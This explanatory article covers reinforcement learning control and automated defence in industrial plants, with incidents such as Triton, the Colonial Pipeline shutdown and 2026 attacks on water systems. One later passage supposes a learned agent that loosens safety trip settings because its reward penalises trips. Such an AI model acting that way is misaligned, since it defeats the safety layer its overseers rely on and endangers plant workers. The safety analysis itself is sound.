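# Safety of Reinforcement Learning Control in Industrial Operational Technology Networks

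## How industrial control works and what reinforcement learning would change

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the highest total score over time. It first became widely known for its results in games and robotics. Over roughly the past decade, engineers have also tried it in industrial plants for two tasks. In process control, a learned program sets valves, heaters and similar equipment to keep a physical process on target. In network defence, a learned program looks for intruders on the plant's control network, then contains and removes them. In both cases, software whose rules nobody wrote acts on equipment that can hurt people, and safety depends on what can stop a bad decision from causing a physical accident.

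The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines operational technology (OT) in its 2023 security guide as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices which do. The definition covers railways and building heating systems as well as refineries.

### One tank, from sensor to operator

A chemical plant might warm a liquid in a tank before passing it to the next unit. The rest of the plant determines how fast the liquid enters the tank. One valve admits steam to a heating coil, and another lets liquid out at the bottom. The operators want the liquid at 60 °C and two metres deep.

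The sensors, a thermometer and a level gauge, send their readings to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and writes its outputs. The program compares the temperature with its target, or set point, and calculates how far to open the steam valve. A motor (the actuator) moves the valve, the liquid warms, and the next reading starts the cycle again. This is called a control loop, and according to NIST, each cycle can take from milliseconds to minutes.

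In a large plant such as a refinery or chemical works, a distributed control system (DCS) coordinates the many control loops. Its supervisory computers send set points to the local controllers and collect data from them. Operators follow the process on screens called human-machine interfaces, where they can change a set point or switch a loop to manual control. A database called the historian stores the readings. Pipelines and power grids, whose equipment is spread over long distances, use a related arrangement called supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA).

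The Purdue model is the usual map of industrial control systems. In *The Purdue Model*, an introduction for the security training body SANS, Mathezer dates it to the early 1990s at Purdue University and points out that its makers never intended it as a security model.

| Level | What sits there | In the tank example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Thermometer, level gauge, the two valves |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC |
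| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | The DCS and the operator's screen |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Site historian, site-wide alarm server |
| 4 | Business network at the site | Office workstations, printers |
| 5 | Enterprise network | Company email, personnel records |

The border between OT and office computing runs between levels 3 and 4. Plants once kept an "air gap" there, with no connection between the two. Mathezer reports that true gaps are now rare because businesses want live plant data, and that plants use firewalls with a buffer zone between them instead. Some practitioners consider the model obsolete for that reason. It is still useful for showing that devices at lower levels have more direct access to the process and fewer protections of their own.

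The level at which a learned program writes its commands largely determines what its errors can affect. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, lists AI uses at each Purdue level. Most of the examples for the plant floor are predictions or advice, such as early warnings of equipment trouble at level 2 or maintenance forecasts at level 3. At level 1, CISA mentions small pre-trained models for tasks like local anomaly detection. An RL controller that changes set points or moves the steam valve itself acts on the process much more directly than most of these uses.

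### Why a plant is not an office

Office computers last three to five years. NIST puts the usual life of OT components at 10 to 15 years and notes that whole systems can last more than 20. The tank's PLC may therefore depend on software whose vendor stopped issuing fixes long ago. It may lack encryption, error logging or even password protection, and have no spare memory for adding them. It may also not have room for a neural network, or for the monitoring software that a learned defender would use to observe the system.

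Timing requirements are also stricter than on the web, where a page that loads half a second late is only an annoyance. A valve command that arrives late or at irregular intervals changes how the loop behaves and can make the temperature oscillate.

Control systems for continuous processes are harder to patch than office systems, which an administrator can patch and reboot overnight. The owner has to plan an outage days or weeks ahead, and both the vendor and the plant need to test the patch before it is installed. Anyone who finds a fault in a learned controller faces the same obstacle to correcting it.

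The largest difference is in the consequences of failure. Information security programmes typically rank confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability. For OT, NIST ranks safety first, then availability, integrity and confidentiality, and states that any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable. That rules out many actions an automated defender might take. For example, NIST says that before owners install an intrusion prevention system, which blocks suspicious traffic without human approval, they should consider what its automatic responses could do to the plant. They may prefer to place it higher in the network, near the border with the office network.

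OT traffic is repetitive and predictable, which helps defenders because unusual messages stand out more than they would on an office network.

### The controllers that plants already have

Any learned controller has to compete with methods that work. In the bottom layer, where loops hold single variables at their set points, the dominant method is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, according to Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*. A PID controller computes the valve opening *u* from the error *e*, the set point minus the measurement:

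$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Suppose the tank is at 57 °C. The error is 3 degrees, and if K_p is 4% of valve travel per degree, the proportional term opens the steam valve by 12%. If the feed becomes colder, the tank permanently needs more steam, but the proportional term supplies extra steam only while there is an error, so on its own it lets the temperature settle below 60 °C. The integral term adds up past error and keeps opening the valve until the error is gone. The derivative term responds to how fast the temperature is changing and eases the valve back before the temperature overshoots. An engineer can read the three gains off a screen and predict roughly what the loop will do.

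PID has trouble when a process changes with time, since someone must then retune the gains, and when loops interfere with one another. Draining the tank faster, for instance, leaves less liquid to heat. For such cases industry has model predictive control (MPC), which Bloor and colleagues call the most established of the advanced methods. At each step the controller uses a model *f* of the process to solve

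$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \phi(x_k,u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\; x_k \in X,\; u_k \in U$$

Here *x* is the condition of the tank, *u* the valve openings, φ the quantity to minimise, such as distance from target plus steam used, and X and U the permitted ranges. The controller applies only the first move of the plan, then measures again and re-solves the problem. The problem includes the limits explicitly, which Bloor and colleagues consider a major advantage over RL. However, somebody must build the model, and the optimisation can be too slow when the process is strongly nonlinear or the choices are on-off.

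RL does the heavy computation during training, so the finished controller can respond almost at once. Model-free RL also needs no equations for the process. However, RL needs a lot of experience to learn from.

### The system that has to work when control fails

A safety instrumented system backs up the ordinary controls of a hazardous process. The tank would have a second thermometer, logic unit and steam valve, used only to shut off the steam if the liquid reached, say, 85 °C. NIST describes each such safety function as a combination of sensors, logic and final control elements that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a predetermined threshold. Traditionally the safety system is physically separate, so that no failure of the ordinary controls can disable it. Some modern products combine the two and let them exchange data. This is convenient, but it also gives a fault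 or an intruder a possible path from one to the other.

Engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that has to act at most once a year, the level limits the probability of failure on each demand. For one that acts more often or continuously, it limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The per-demand figures below follow Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, and the hourly figures follow Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*.

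| SIL | Probability of failure per demand | At worst | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 1 in 10 demands | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns of figures agree at the changeover point. A year has 8,760 hours, so if a function faces one demand a year and fails one time in ten, its rate of dangerous failure is about 10⁻⁵ per hour.

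These failure rates are hard to demonstrate by testing. To show with 95% confidence that a controller stays below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the limit for the weakest grade, engineers would have to run it for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. For SIL 3, they would need more than 3,000 years. They can show that fixed logic with a few thresholds meets these limits by analysing its design and the failure rates of its parts. A neural network with many thousands of weights is much harder to analyse this way, which is a strong practical reason to keep learned software out of the safety function and leave that function to the conventional system.

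### The learning problem

The standard formal description of an RL task is the Markov decision process, which Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) write as (S, A, P, R, γ) in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. S is the set of states. For the tank, a state consists of its temperature, level, feed conditions and valve positions. A is the set of actions, here the changes to the two valves. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. R is the set of possible rewards, the scores the agent (the learning program) receives at each step.

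The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. The agent's aim is to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

With one-minute steps and a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 69 minutes away counts half as much as an immediate one. A slow consequence, such as fouling that builds up on the heating coil over weeks, hardly counts.

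What the agent learns is a policy, π(a | s), a rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Many algorithms get there by estimating the value Q(s, a): the total discounted reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible from then on. The best values satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent can improve its estimates from observed steps without knowing P. But it can only learn about actions that somebody has tried, so during training it must sometimes explore, which means choosing an action other than the one that currently looks best.

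Designers express their aims through the reward function, and it is easy to leave something out. Suppose the reward for the tank penalises temperature error and steam use but not wear. The best policy under that reward may swing the steam valve back and forth every few seconds for tiny gains, and ruin the valve within months. Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*, built this kind of conflict into a test problem based on their experience with gas and wind turbines at Siemens. Their reward is minus consumption minus three times fatigue, and the settings that lower operating cost raise fatigue. The weight of three reflects a judgement about how much fatigue matters relative to consumption, and the agent optimises for exactly that weighting.

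### What the agent cannot observe, and limits that hold on average

The Markov assumption is that the present state contains everything relevant to the future. Plant measurements rarely contain that much information. If steam takes two minutes to affect the thermometer, for example, the current reading doesn't reflect steam added in the last two minutes. A partially observable Markov decision process models this problem by adding a set of observations and the probability of each one in a given state. The agent must then act on its history of observations, or on a probability distribution over the states it might be in.

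Hein and colleagues deliberately made it hard to link actions to their effects in their benchmark. An action does not affect operating cost for five steps. Its effect is then spread over the next five, strongest in the middle, with noise that grows with the cost. Several variables that influence the outcome are also missing from the observations. An agent that credits each reward to its latest action will misjudge what its actions do.

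Control networks are even harder to observe. Hicks and colleagues note that one workstation disk may hold a terabyte of state. A typical simulated defender receives about one bit per machine, which indicates whether a detector has flagged it.

Safety limits need their own place in the problem. The standard tool is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a second score *c* for undesirable events and a ceiling κ on its expected total:

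$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le \kappa$$

A constraint on an expected value limits only the average, so it can allow long violations if they are rare. Suppose *c* counts minutes above 80 °C, discounting is ignored, and the constraint allows an average of one such minute a day. A policy that never exceeds 80 °C for 99 days and then spends 100 minutes above it on the hundredth satisfies the constraint. Bloor and colleagues call this kind of guarantee statistical safety and judge it insufficient for most engineering systems, which need hard safety, meaning a limit that holds at every step.

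A stricter formulation requires the process to stay within limits with probability at least 1 − δ at each step. How much protection this gives depends on δ. With one-minute steps and a δ of 1%, the tank may still exceed its limit for about 14 minutes a day.

Training adds a further problem, because a common method lets the agent break the limit repeatedly while it learns. The method penalizes violations, raising the penalty while the average is over the ceiling and lowering it while the average is under, so violations continue until the penalty settles. Bloor and colleagues argue that process engineering needs hard safety during learning as well as afterwards, and that the standard methods mostly offer statistical safety for a policy that has finished learning. This has led to interest in adding a safety filter, which changes a proposed action as little as possible to keep the process within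 limits.

### Why nobody learns by trial and error on a live plant

At the start of training, an agent acts more or less at random to learn what its actions do. On the tank, it might open the steam valve fully while the liquid is low. This is harmless in a simulator, but on the plant it can ruin a batch or a heating coil, and the damage could be much worse if the safety system has a hidden fault. Hein and colleagues add that nobody can predict how a given learning algorithm will behave on a given machine.

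Training on a real plant would take too long even if it were safe. A million steps is an ordinary training run in simulation, but at one step a minute it would take almost two years on a real tank, and nobody can reset the tank to its starting condition after each mistake. Training an agent to defend a network is difficult for a different reason. The agent learns from attacks, and no owner will let a half-trained agent practise on a working control network while somebody attacks it.

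Developers therefore train in a simulator or on recorded operating data (offline RL), and sometimes allow careful fine-tuning on the real equipment later. Simulators and recorded data can each mislead the agent in different ways. For simulators, Bloor and colleagues usefully distinguish uncertainty about the values in a model from uncertainty about its structure. If engineers are unsure how well the coil transfers heat, they can train the agent across a range of values. But if their model omits fouling, varying the values it already contains will not add it. The loss of performance when a policy moves from the simulator to the real system is called the simulation-to-reality gap.

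### How each job goes wrong

An error in process control directly affects the physical process. If the policy opens the steam valve too far, the temperature climbs. A tank of liquid heats slowly, so an operator may have minutes to notice and switch the loop to manual control. If nobody does, the safety system cuts the steam at 85 °C. Most errors would only spoil product, waste energy or cause an unplanned shutdown. However, the safety system does not prevent harm below its threshold, so a policy could hold the tank at 84 °C all week without tripping it.

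A network defender scans machines, blocks traffic and restores computers to a clean state, but it does not move valves. It can fail by missing an intruder, in which case the harm is whatever the intruder does next, or by acting against legitimate activity. If it mistakes an engineer's maintenance session for an attack and isolates the operator's workstation, the PLC goes on controlling the tank, but the operator can no longer see it or change a set point. If it cuts the PLC's link to the DCS, it may itself cause the shutdown that an attacker would have wanted, because NIST lists lost communications among the events that can trigger a plant's fail-safe logic. The safety system is little help against this sort of error because it responds to temperatures and pressures, not to whether the operator can see the process.

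With typical reward values, an agent can easily fall into the second failure. Hicks and colleagues give an example in which the defender loses 2 points when a machine is compromised, loses 1 for restoring a machine and gains 0.1 for leaving things alone. Suppose the loss of 2 recurs at every step, ten steps remain, and the agent must restore a suspect machine now or never. Restoring scores 1.1 points less than waiting if the machine is clean, but avoids a loss of 20 if it is compromised, so the agent does better on average by restoring whenever the probability of compromise exceeds about 5.5%. That threshold may be sensible for an office laptop, but for the only screen that shows the tank, it means many needless blackouts for every real intrusion. Hicks and colleagues warn about using one number for both a user's machine and an operational server. They also warn that a defender trained in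 a simulator without ordinary users may learn to defend well while badly disrupting normal traffic.

The two jobs also differ in what the agent has to handle. A distillation column's behavior changes as equipment ages and feedstock varies, whereas an intruder may deliberately study the agent for weaknesses.

### How far simulated success has travelled

An October 2025 survey by Bloor and colleagues broadly reviews the published work on RL for process control. Much of this work applies actor-critic algorithms, in which one network proposes actions and a second estimates their long-run value, to problems such as tank systems, polymerisation reactors and distillation columns. The results are often good, and in some studies RL outperforms nonlinear MPC. Yet Bloor and colleagues find "a persistent gap" between these simulated successes and practical industrial deployment. They suggest the cause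 may be the amount of trial data that many RL algorithms need.

That explanation is probably incomplete, because the survey also identifies guarantees that RL lacks. Standard RL formulations do not in themselves guarantee that a loop will be stable or return exactly to its set point, both of which plants regard as basic. They also cannot yet guarantee that hard limits will be respected, and according to the survey, this still requires significant research. A plant manager with a working PID loop could therefore decline RL even with ample data.

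There are exceptions, such as the work by Gil and colleagues that the survey describes. They trained an agent on the records of an ordinary PID controller for the acidity of an open algae reactor, so it began by imitating a safe controller, and then fine-tuned it daily on the real reactor. Companies publish little about the controllers they run, so a survey of papers may understate industrial use. One industrial example is the ENEOS distillation column in Japan, which has been run by a learned controller since 2022.

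Bloor and colleagues expect RL to succeed mostly as an addition to classical control. For well-understood processes, they would use it to choose set points and keep proven controllers underneath. On the tank, the agent might pick a target between 58 and 62 °C based on the price of steam and leave the valve to the PID loop. Its worst decision would then be a poor target within a range that engineers have already approved. For processes that nobody can model well, they see a case for learning the control policy directly from plant data. The safety case is weakest for these processes, because without a good model there is no good simulator in which to find the policy's mistakes.

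## Three incidents that show what errors in industrial control cost

People caused the 2017 intrusion at a Saudi petrochemical plant, the 2021 shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline and the 2026 attacks on American water systems, and reinforcement learning played no part in them. But a valve responds to a bad command the same way whether an intruder, a tired operator or a learned policy sent it, so these incidents give some idea of the consequences an agent's mistakes could have.

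### Triton, 2017

In 2017, intruders installed malware that investigators later called Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Triton was the first publicly known malware built to tamper with a safety instrumented system, the separate equipment that shuts a process down when the ordinary controls fail.

According to later press accounts, the controllers protected the plant's burners and its sulphur recovery units. A burner management system cuts the fuel when a furnace flame goes out, because unburned gas could otherwise collect there and explode. Sulphur recovery units convert hydrogen sulphide, which refiners strip out of oil and gas, into solid sulphur. Hydrogen sulphide kills almost at once at a concentration of about one part per thousand in air.

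The plant tripped because the intruders made a mistake. Each safety controller, a Triconex model from Schneider Electric, contains three processors that run the same program and check one another. The security company FireEye investigated and found that the program failed a validation check between the processors. The manufacturer designed the controllers to treat such a mismatch as a fault and go to the safe state, so they shut the process down even though no temperature or pressure had crossed a limit. This happened in June and again in August. After the first trip, engineers looked for an equipment fault and restarted the plant with the intruders still on its network. They found the malware only after the second trip.

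FireEye described three ways to misuse such access. The intruders could trip the plant at will. They could stop the safety controllers from acting, leaving the plant exposed to the next ordinary fault. They could also disable the safety controllers and then use the ordinary control system to push the process into danger, which could have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas at this plant. FireEye thought the intruders wanted to cause physical damage, since they already had a foothold in the distributed control system and could have attempted a shutdown from there. In 2022, US prosecutors unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian state research institute, likewise alleging that the malware would have let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal.

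Nobody was injured in the two trips, largely through luck. If the altered program had passed the check, the plant would have kept running with protection that no longer worked, and the operators would have had no reason to suspect it.

### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline operates about 5,500 miles of pipeline between Texas and the New York area. It carries about 2.5 million barrels of petrol, diesel and jet fuel a day, about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, a control room employee found a ransom note on a computer. A criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted machines on the company's office network. Joseph Blount, then the chief executive, told the Senate that staff began shutting down the pipeline about an hour later and that all of it had stopped by 6:10.

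As far as investigators could tell, the ransomware never reached the computers that run the pipeline. Blount said the company stopped the flow to keep the malware from spreading to them. Some press reports said Colonial stopped it because the company could not bill customers while the office systems were down. In both explanations, the physical loss came from the company's response to the attack.

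The Colonial pipeline stopped for more than five days, and deliveries took several more to return to normal. At its usual rate, it would have carried about 13.6 million barrels in that time, worth over $1 billion at a wholesale price of roughly $2 a gallon. This figure overstates the damage because most of the fuel was delayed rather than lost. Drivers panic-bought fuel, and more than 10,000 filling stations ran out. Colonial paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, which was far less than the value of the delayed fuel. The Justice Department later recovered most of the bitcoin.

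Colonial's decision may still have been right given what the company knew at six in the morning. Nobody yet knew how far the intruders had got, and a pipeline under hostile control could rupture. The federal pipeline regulator mainly criticised Colonial's preparation. In 2022 it proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million, arguing that the company's failure to plan for manual shutdown and restart had contributed to the outage's national effects.

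A learned defender with authority to isolate a control network could make the same choice in seconds, and on weaker evidence than a ransom note. Whether it chose well would depend on how heavily its training had penalized the shutdown. If the simulator subtracted one point for isolating any machine, as in the toy rewards that Hicks and colleagues discuss, the agent could not have learned from training that isolating one particular machine would cut off almost half of a coast's fuel.

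### American water systems, 2026

In late July 2026, water utilities in Minnesota began to lose contact with their equipment. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said on 30 July that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since the 27th (*Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers*, 2026). The attackers had found controllers reachable from the open internet and changed the devices' passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer see or command the equipment. The methods were crude. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) cites an analyst at the water sector's information-sharing body, who said many of the devices had weak passwords or none. US intelligence officials thought Iran was probably responsible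 for the Minnesota attacks, but their agencies had reached no definitive conclusion.

The published totals differ because they count different things. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a tally of 55 systems in nine states, including 36 systems in Minnesota, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compiled from public coverage. The number of states was probably higher. The Record's *Cyberattacks on water systems expand to 12 states as South Dakota, Georgia announce incidents* cites ABC News for a figure of at least 12, and CBS News heard the same from its own sources. The largest official count is from CISA, which said in late August that it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities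 Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). That figure covers the whole month and includes systems that attackers targeted, whether or not service was affected. Even the largest of these counts is a tiny share of the more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems in the United States.

The think tank graded the damage from every attack but one as low or medium-low. The exception was in Georgia, where attackers locked out the operators and shut down a pump station. Water pressure fell, and the Clayton County Water Authority told customers to boil their water until tests showed it was safe. The FBI and EPA also received reports of flooding, and they say a loss of pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes even when the taps still run.

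Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, is an example of how utilities coped. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes an operator arriving on a Monday morning to find the treatment plant's pump stopped. Crews took the plant offline, the town drew on a storage tank, and officials asked residents to use less water. Within a couple of hours, workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow.

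Other utilities ran by hand for longer. CISA (2026) mentions "sustained manual operations" among the results of the campaign. Running by hand is expensive for a small town. In University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*, Braham's mayor said that staff could not change anything in the treatment process unless somebody was inside the plant, and that hiring another person would strain the budget. According to the FBI and EPA, how badly an attack hurt a utility depended partly on whether the utility could switch to manual operation and whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it.

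A more dangerous kind of tampering appeared before the late-July wave. The FBI, CISA and five other US agencies describe it in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory they updated on 22 July. At one American site, intruders left most of a controller's program working but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so that systems could become unsafe without warning the operators. Operators notice a lockout at once, but if their screens look normal, they may not discover this kind of tampering until the process fails.

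### Four kinds of error

These incidents contain or come close to four errors that a learned program could make. The first is mainly a risk for an agent that runs the process, and the third for one that defends the network. Either agent could cause a needless shutdown, or disable a safety layer if its owner had given it access to one.

| Error | How a learned program could make it | Closest case | Can the owner undo it? |
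|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful control action | It drives a valve, pump or heater outside safe limits | What Triton's intruders could have done next | Often, if someone notices in time; not after an explosion or a toxic release |
| Needless shutdown | It stops equipment, or cuts a link the equipment needs, when the danger does not justify it | Colonial, if the controls were never at risk | Mostly, at the cost of lost time and a risky restart |
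| Missed intrusion | It treats an attacker's activity as normal | The Saudi plant between June and August 2017 | Yes, until the intruder acts |
| Disabled safety layer | It changes, blocks or overrides a trip or an alarm | Triton; the site in the July 2026 advisory | Yes, if someone finds it before the process needs it |

None of the three incidents went as far as a full-scale harmful control action, but ordinary industrial accidents show the damage one could cause. In 2005, at BP's refinery in Texas City, operators overfilled a distillation tower while a faulty gauge showed the level falling and a high-level alarm failed to sound. Flammable liquid overflowed and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion. The operators were responding to a wrong reading, and a learned controller would do the same if its inputs included that gauge and nothing that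 contradicted it.

That accident happened during a startup, which is one reason not to assume that shutdowns are harmless. Starting and stopping a process takes it through conditions that are rare in normal operation, and operators have had less practice handling them. A defender that needlessly trips a plant five times a year also forces five extra restarts.

Needless isolation also does harm, and the water attacks give some idea of how much. The attackers cut the link between operators and controllers, and a network defender does the same when it isolates a controller it believes to be compromised. An agent that wrongly isolated Braham's pump controller could have left the town in much the same position as the attackers did, though its owner could presumably have reversed the action sooner. This risk is already a practical question for the water sector, because McLaughlin reports that Vanderbilt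 University and a volunteer programme for rural utilities are working, with funding from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, to train AI agents that would defend water systems in real time.

### Why the costs lie so far apart

Pumping stopped for a couple of hours at Braham, Colonial's fuel deliveries to the East Coast stopped for more than five days, and 15 people died at Texas City. Some of the difference comes from how much energy or poison the equipment contained. A stopped water pump releases nothing, whereas a furnace full of unburned gas can destroy the building around it.

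The harm from an outage also depends on how long it lasts, but does not grow in proportion. Braham had a tank, so for a few hours the outage caused its residents little more than inconvenience. Without stored water, the same outage could be serious. Joshua Corman, a specialist in industrial security, told CNN (2026) that a hospital without water is out of action in two to four hours. The harm from an error can thus stay close to zero while the reserve lasts and then rise steeply. Training an agent with a fixed penalty per minute of outage would misrepresent how the harm grows over time.

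The safety layer matters more than either of these because an error there multiplies the effect of every other error. Suppose the liquid in the heated tank becomes dangerous if the steam stays on past 85 °C. Under ordinary control, the temperature reaches 85 °C once in ten years, and the safety function fails on one demand in a hundred, the highest failure rate SIL 2 permits.

| | Safety function works as rated | Safety function disabled |
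|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller, one demand in ten years | One accident in 1,000 years | One in 10 years |
| Poor learned controller, one demand a year | One in 100 years | One a year |

The poor controller increases the frequency of accidents tenfold, and disabling the safety function increases it a hundredfold. With both failures, an accident that was a remote possibility happens once a year. This estimate depends on the two failures being independent, but at the Saudi plant an intruder could have caused both.

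However, the tank runs as before when the safety function is disabled, and on average ten years pass before the ordinary controller needs the protection. Until then, nothing in a learning agent's reward would mark the change as a mistake. If the reward also penalised trips for lost production, an agent that could alter trip settings would score better by loosening them. Increasing the penalty for accidents does not reliably fix this when the training data contains no accidents. Keeping the agent's commands from reaching the safety system reliably prevents at least this route to harm.

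A missed intrusion also costs nothing at first, and it has no fixed price afterwards. The defender's error in June 2017 would have been worth a few days of lost production if the intruders had left, and perhaps many lives if their software had worked. This makes it hard to say how suspicious a defender should be. In the simplest case, where a shutdown costs *S* and fully prevents a harm *H*, shutting down pays on average when the probability *p* of a real and dangerous intrusion satisfies

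$$p > \frac{S}{H}$$

If the harm from waiting would be 1,000 times as great as the harm from a shutdown, the agent should act at a probability of 0.1%, and an agent that acts exactly at that threshold will be wrong 999 times in 1,000. At Braham, where people could run the pump by hand and the tank gave them time, the harm from waiting may have been no greater than the harm from disconnecting. If so, the agent should hardly ever disconnect on suspicion alone. No single threshold suits all of these sites, and an agent trained at one would apply the wrong threshold at another.

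The formula also assigns a value to harms that money cannot reverse. Colonial's customers eventually got their fuel, and Clayton County lifted its boil-water notice, but nobody can restore a life, and a plant may wait many months for a made-to-order replacement compressor or reactor. Trial and error works only when another trial is possible, so engineers usually give irreversible outcomes a hard limit instead of a weight in the sum. Bloor and colleagues draw this distinction between hard and statistical safety.

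An error that is minor at one site can become serious when it is repeated at many. The FBI and EPA point out that contractors had set up the networks of several victims in similar ways, which may have let the attackers repeat the same attack on one customer after another. A vendor that sold the same trained policy to a hundred utilities would create a similar weakness. Running a pump by hand is a nuisance for one town, but if a hundred towns had to do it on the same morning, they would compete for the same few technicians.

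### No well-known accident from a learned controller

There appears to be no well-known public report of a reinforcement learning controller injuring anyone or wrecking equipment at an industrial plant. This is mildly reassuring, because fatal explosions and large toxic releases are hard to hide. If learned controllers had caused several, investigators would probably have reported that cause in at least one case.

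Companies rarely publish smaller harms such as near misses, spoiled batches or worn-out valves, and an investigator may not think to suspect the controller. Engineers at the Saudi plant at first mistook an attack on their safety system for an equipment fault, and Braham's operator at first saw only a pump that didn't work. Maintenance staff could likewise record a learned policy's bad decision as a sticking valve.

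The clean record is also short. If 50 learned controllers had each run for two years without a serious accident, those 100 controller-years would rule out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above about 3% a year per controller. Owners of hazardous plants commonly aim for at most one fatal accident in 10,000 years.

The record also provides little evidence about learned controllers in general, because owners have mostly kept them to narrow tasks, with limits on their commands and a conventional controller ready to take over. If those safeguards explain the lack of accidents, the record supports keeping them.

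## A distillation column run by a learned controller since 2022

A reinforcement learning agent has set two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, since January 2022. This is probably the longest publicly documented use of a learned controller in a chemical plant. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR when the trial began and was transferred to ENEOS Materials in April 2022. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, developed the learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

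### Two valves that needed a person

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling point. Heat drives the more volatile substance up the column as vapour, and the rest stays behind as liquid. At Yokkaichi the substances boil at nearly the same temperature, so the column is sensitive to small disturbances, and a swing in the liquid level can make the product impure. Because steam costs money, the column runs on waste heat as far as possible and uses steam only to make up the difference.

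According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could suddenly change the air temperature and disrupt both.

Plant staff interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* had tried and failed to automate the valves with the plant's DCS and with advanced process control, in which a mathematical model supplies set points to ordinary PID loops. This is good evidence that the problem was hard, but weaker evidence that it needed reinforcement learning, since nobody appears to have published a comparison of the agent with a newly designed model predictive controller on this column. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*,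 tested an algorithm related to the agent's on a whole simulated chemical plant and reported performance comparable to that of a state-of-the-art model-based controller.

### Learning in small steps

Yokogawa's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, builds on dynamic policy programming, which addresses a weakness of ordinary value-based learning. Value estimates from a few samples are noisy, so an agent that switches to whichever action currently looks best will often switch because of noise.

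Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2010), in *Dynamic Policy Programming*, subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the new policy π departs from the previous one, π̄:

$$r(s,a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a'|s)}{\bar\pi(a'|s)}$$

The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. A small η makes the penalty heavy. Under this penalty, the best policy gives each action its old probability multiplied by an exponential of its estimated value, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

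In practice the algorithm keeps a running preference Ψ for every action in every state and updates it in rounds:

$$\Psi_{k+1}(s,a) = \Psi_k(s,a) + r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\bar\Psi_k(s')\right] - \bar\Psi_k(s), \qquad \pi_k(a|s) \propto e^{\eta\Psi_k(s,a)}$$

Here Ψ̄ is the average preference in a state, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each action. An action's preference increases when its reward plus the discounted average for the next state exceeds the average for the current state.

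Suppose that in some state, opening a valve slightly is worth one point more than leaving it alone, and both choices lead to the same next state. With η at 0.1 and no initial preference, the agent opens the valve 52.5% of the time after one round, 73% after ten and 95% after thirty. If noise reverses the comparison in one round, the agent ends up two rounds behind where it would have been, whereas an agent that always took the action that looked best would switch entirely to the wrong one.

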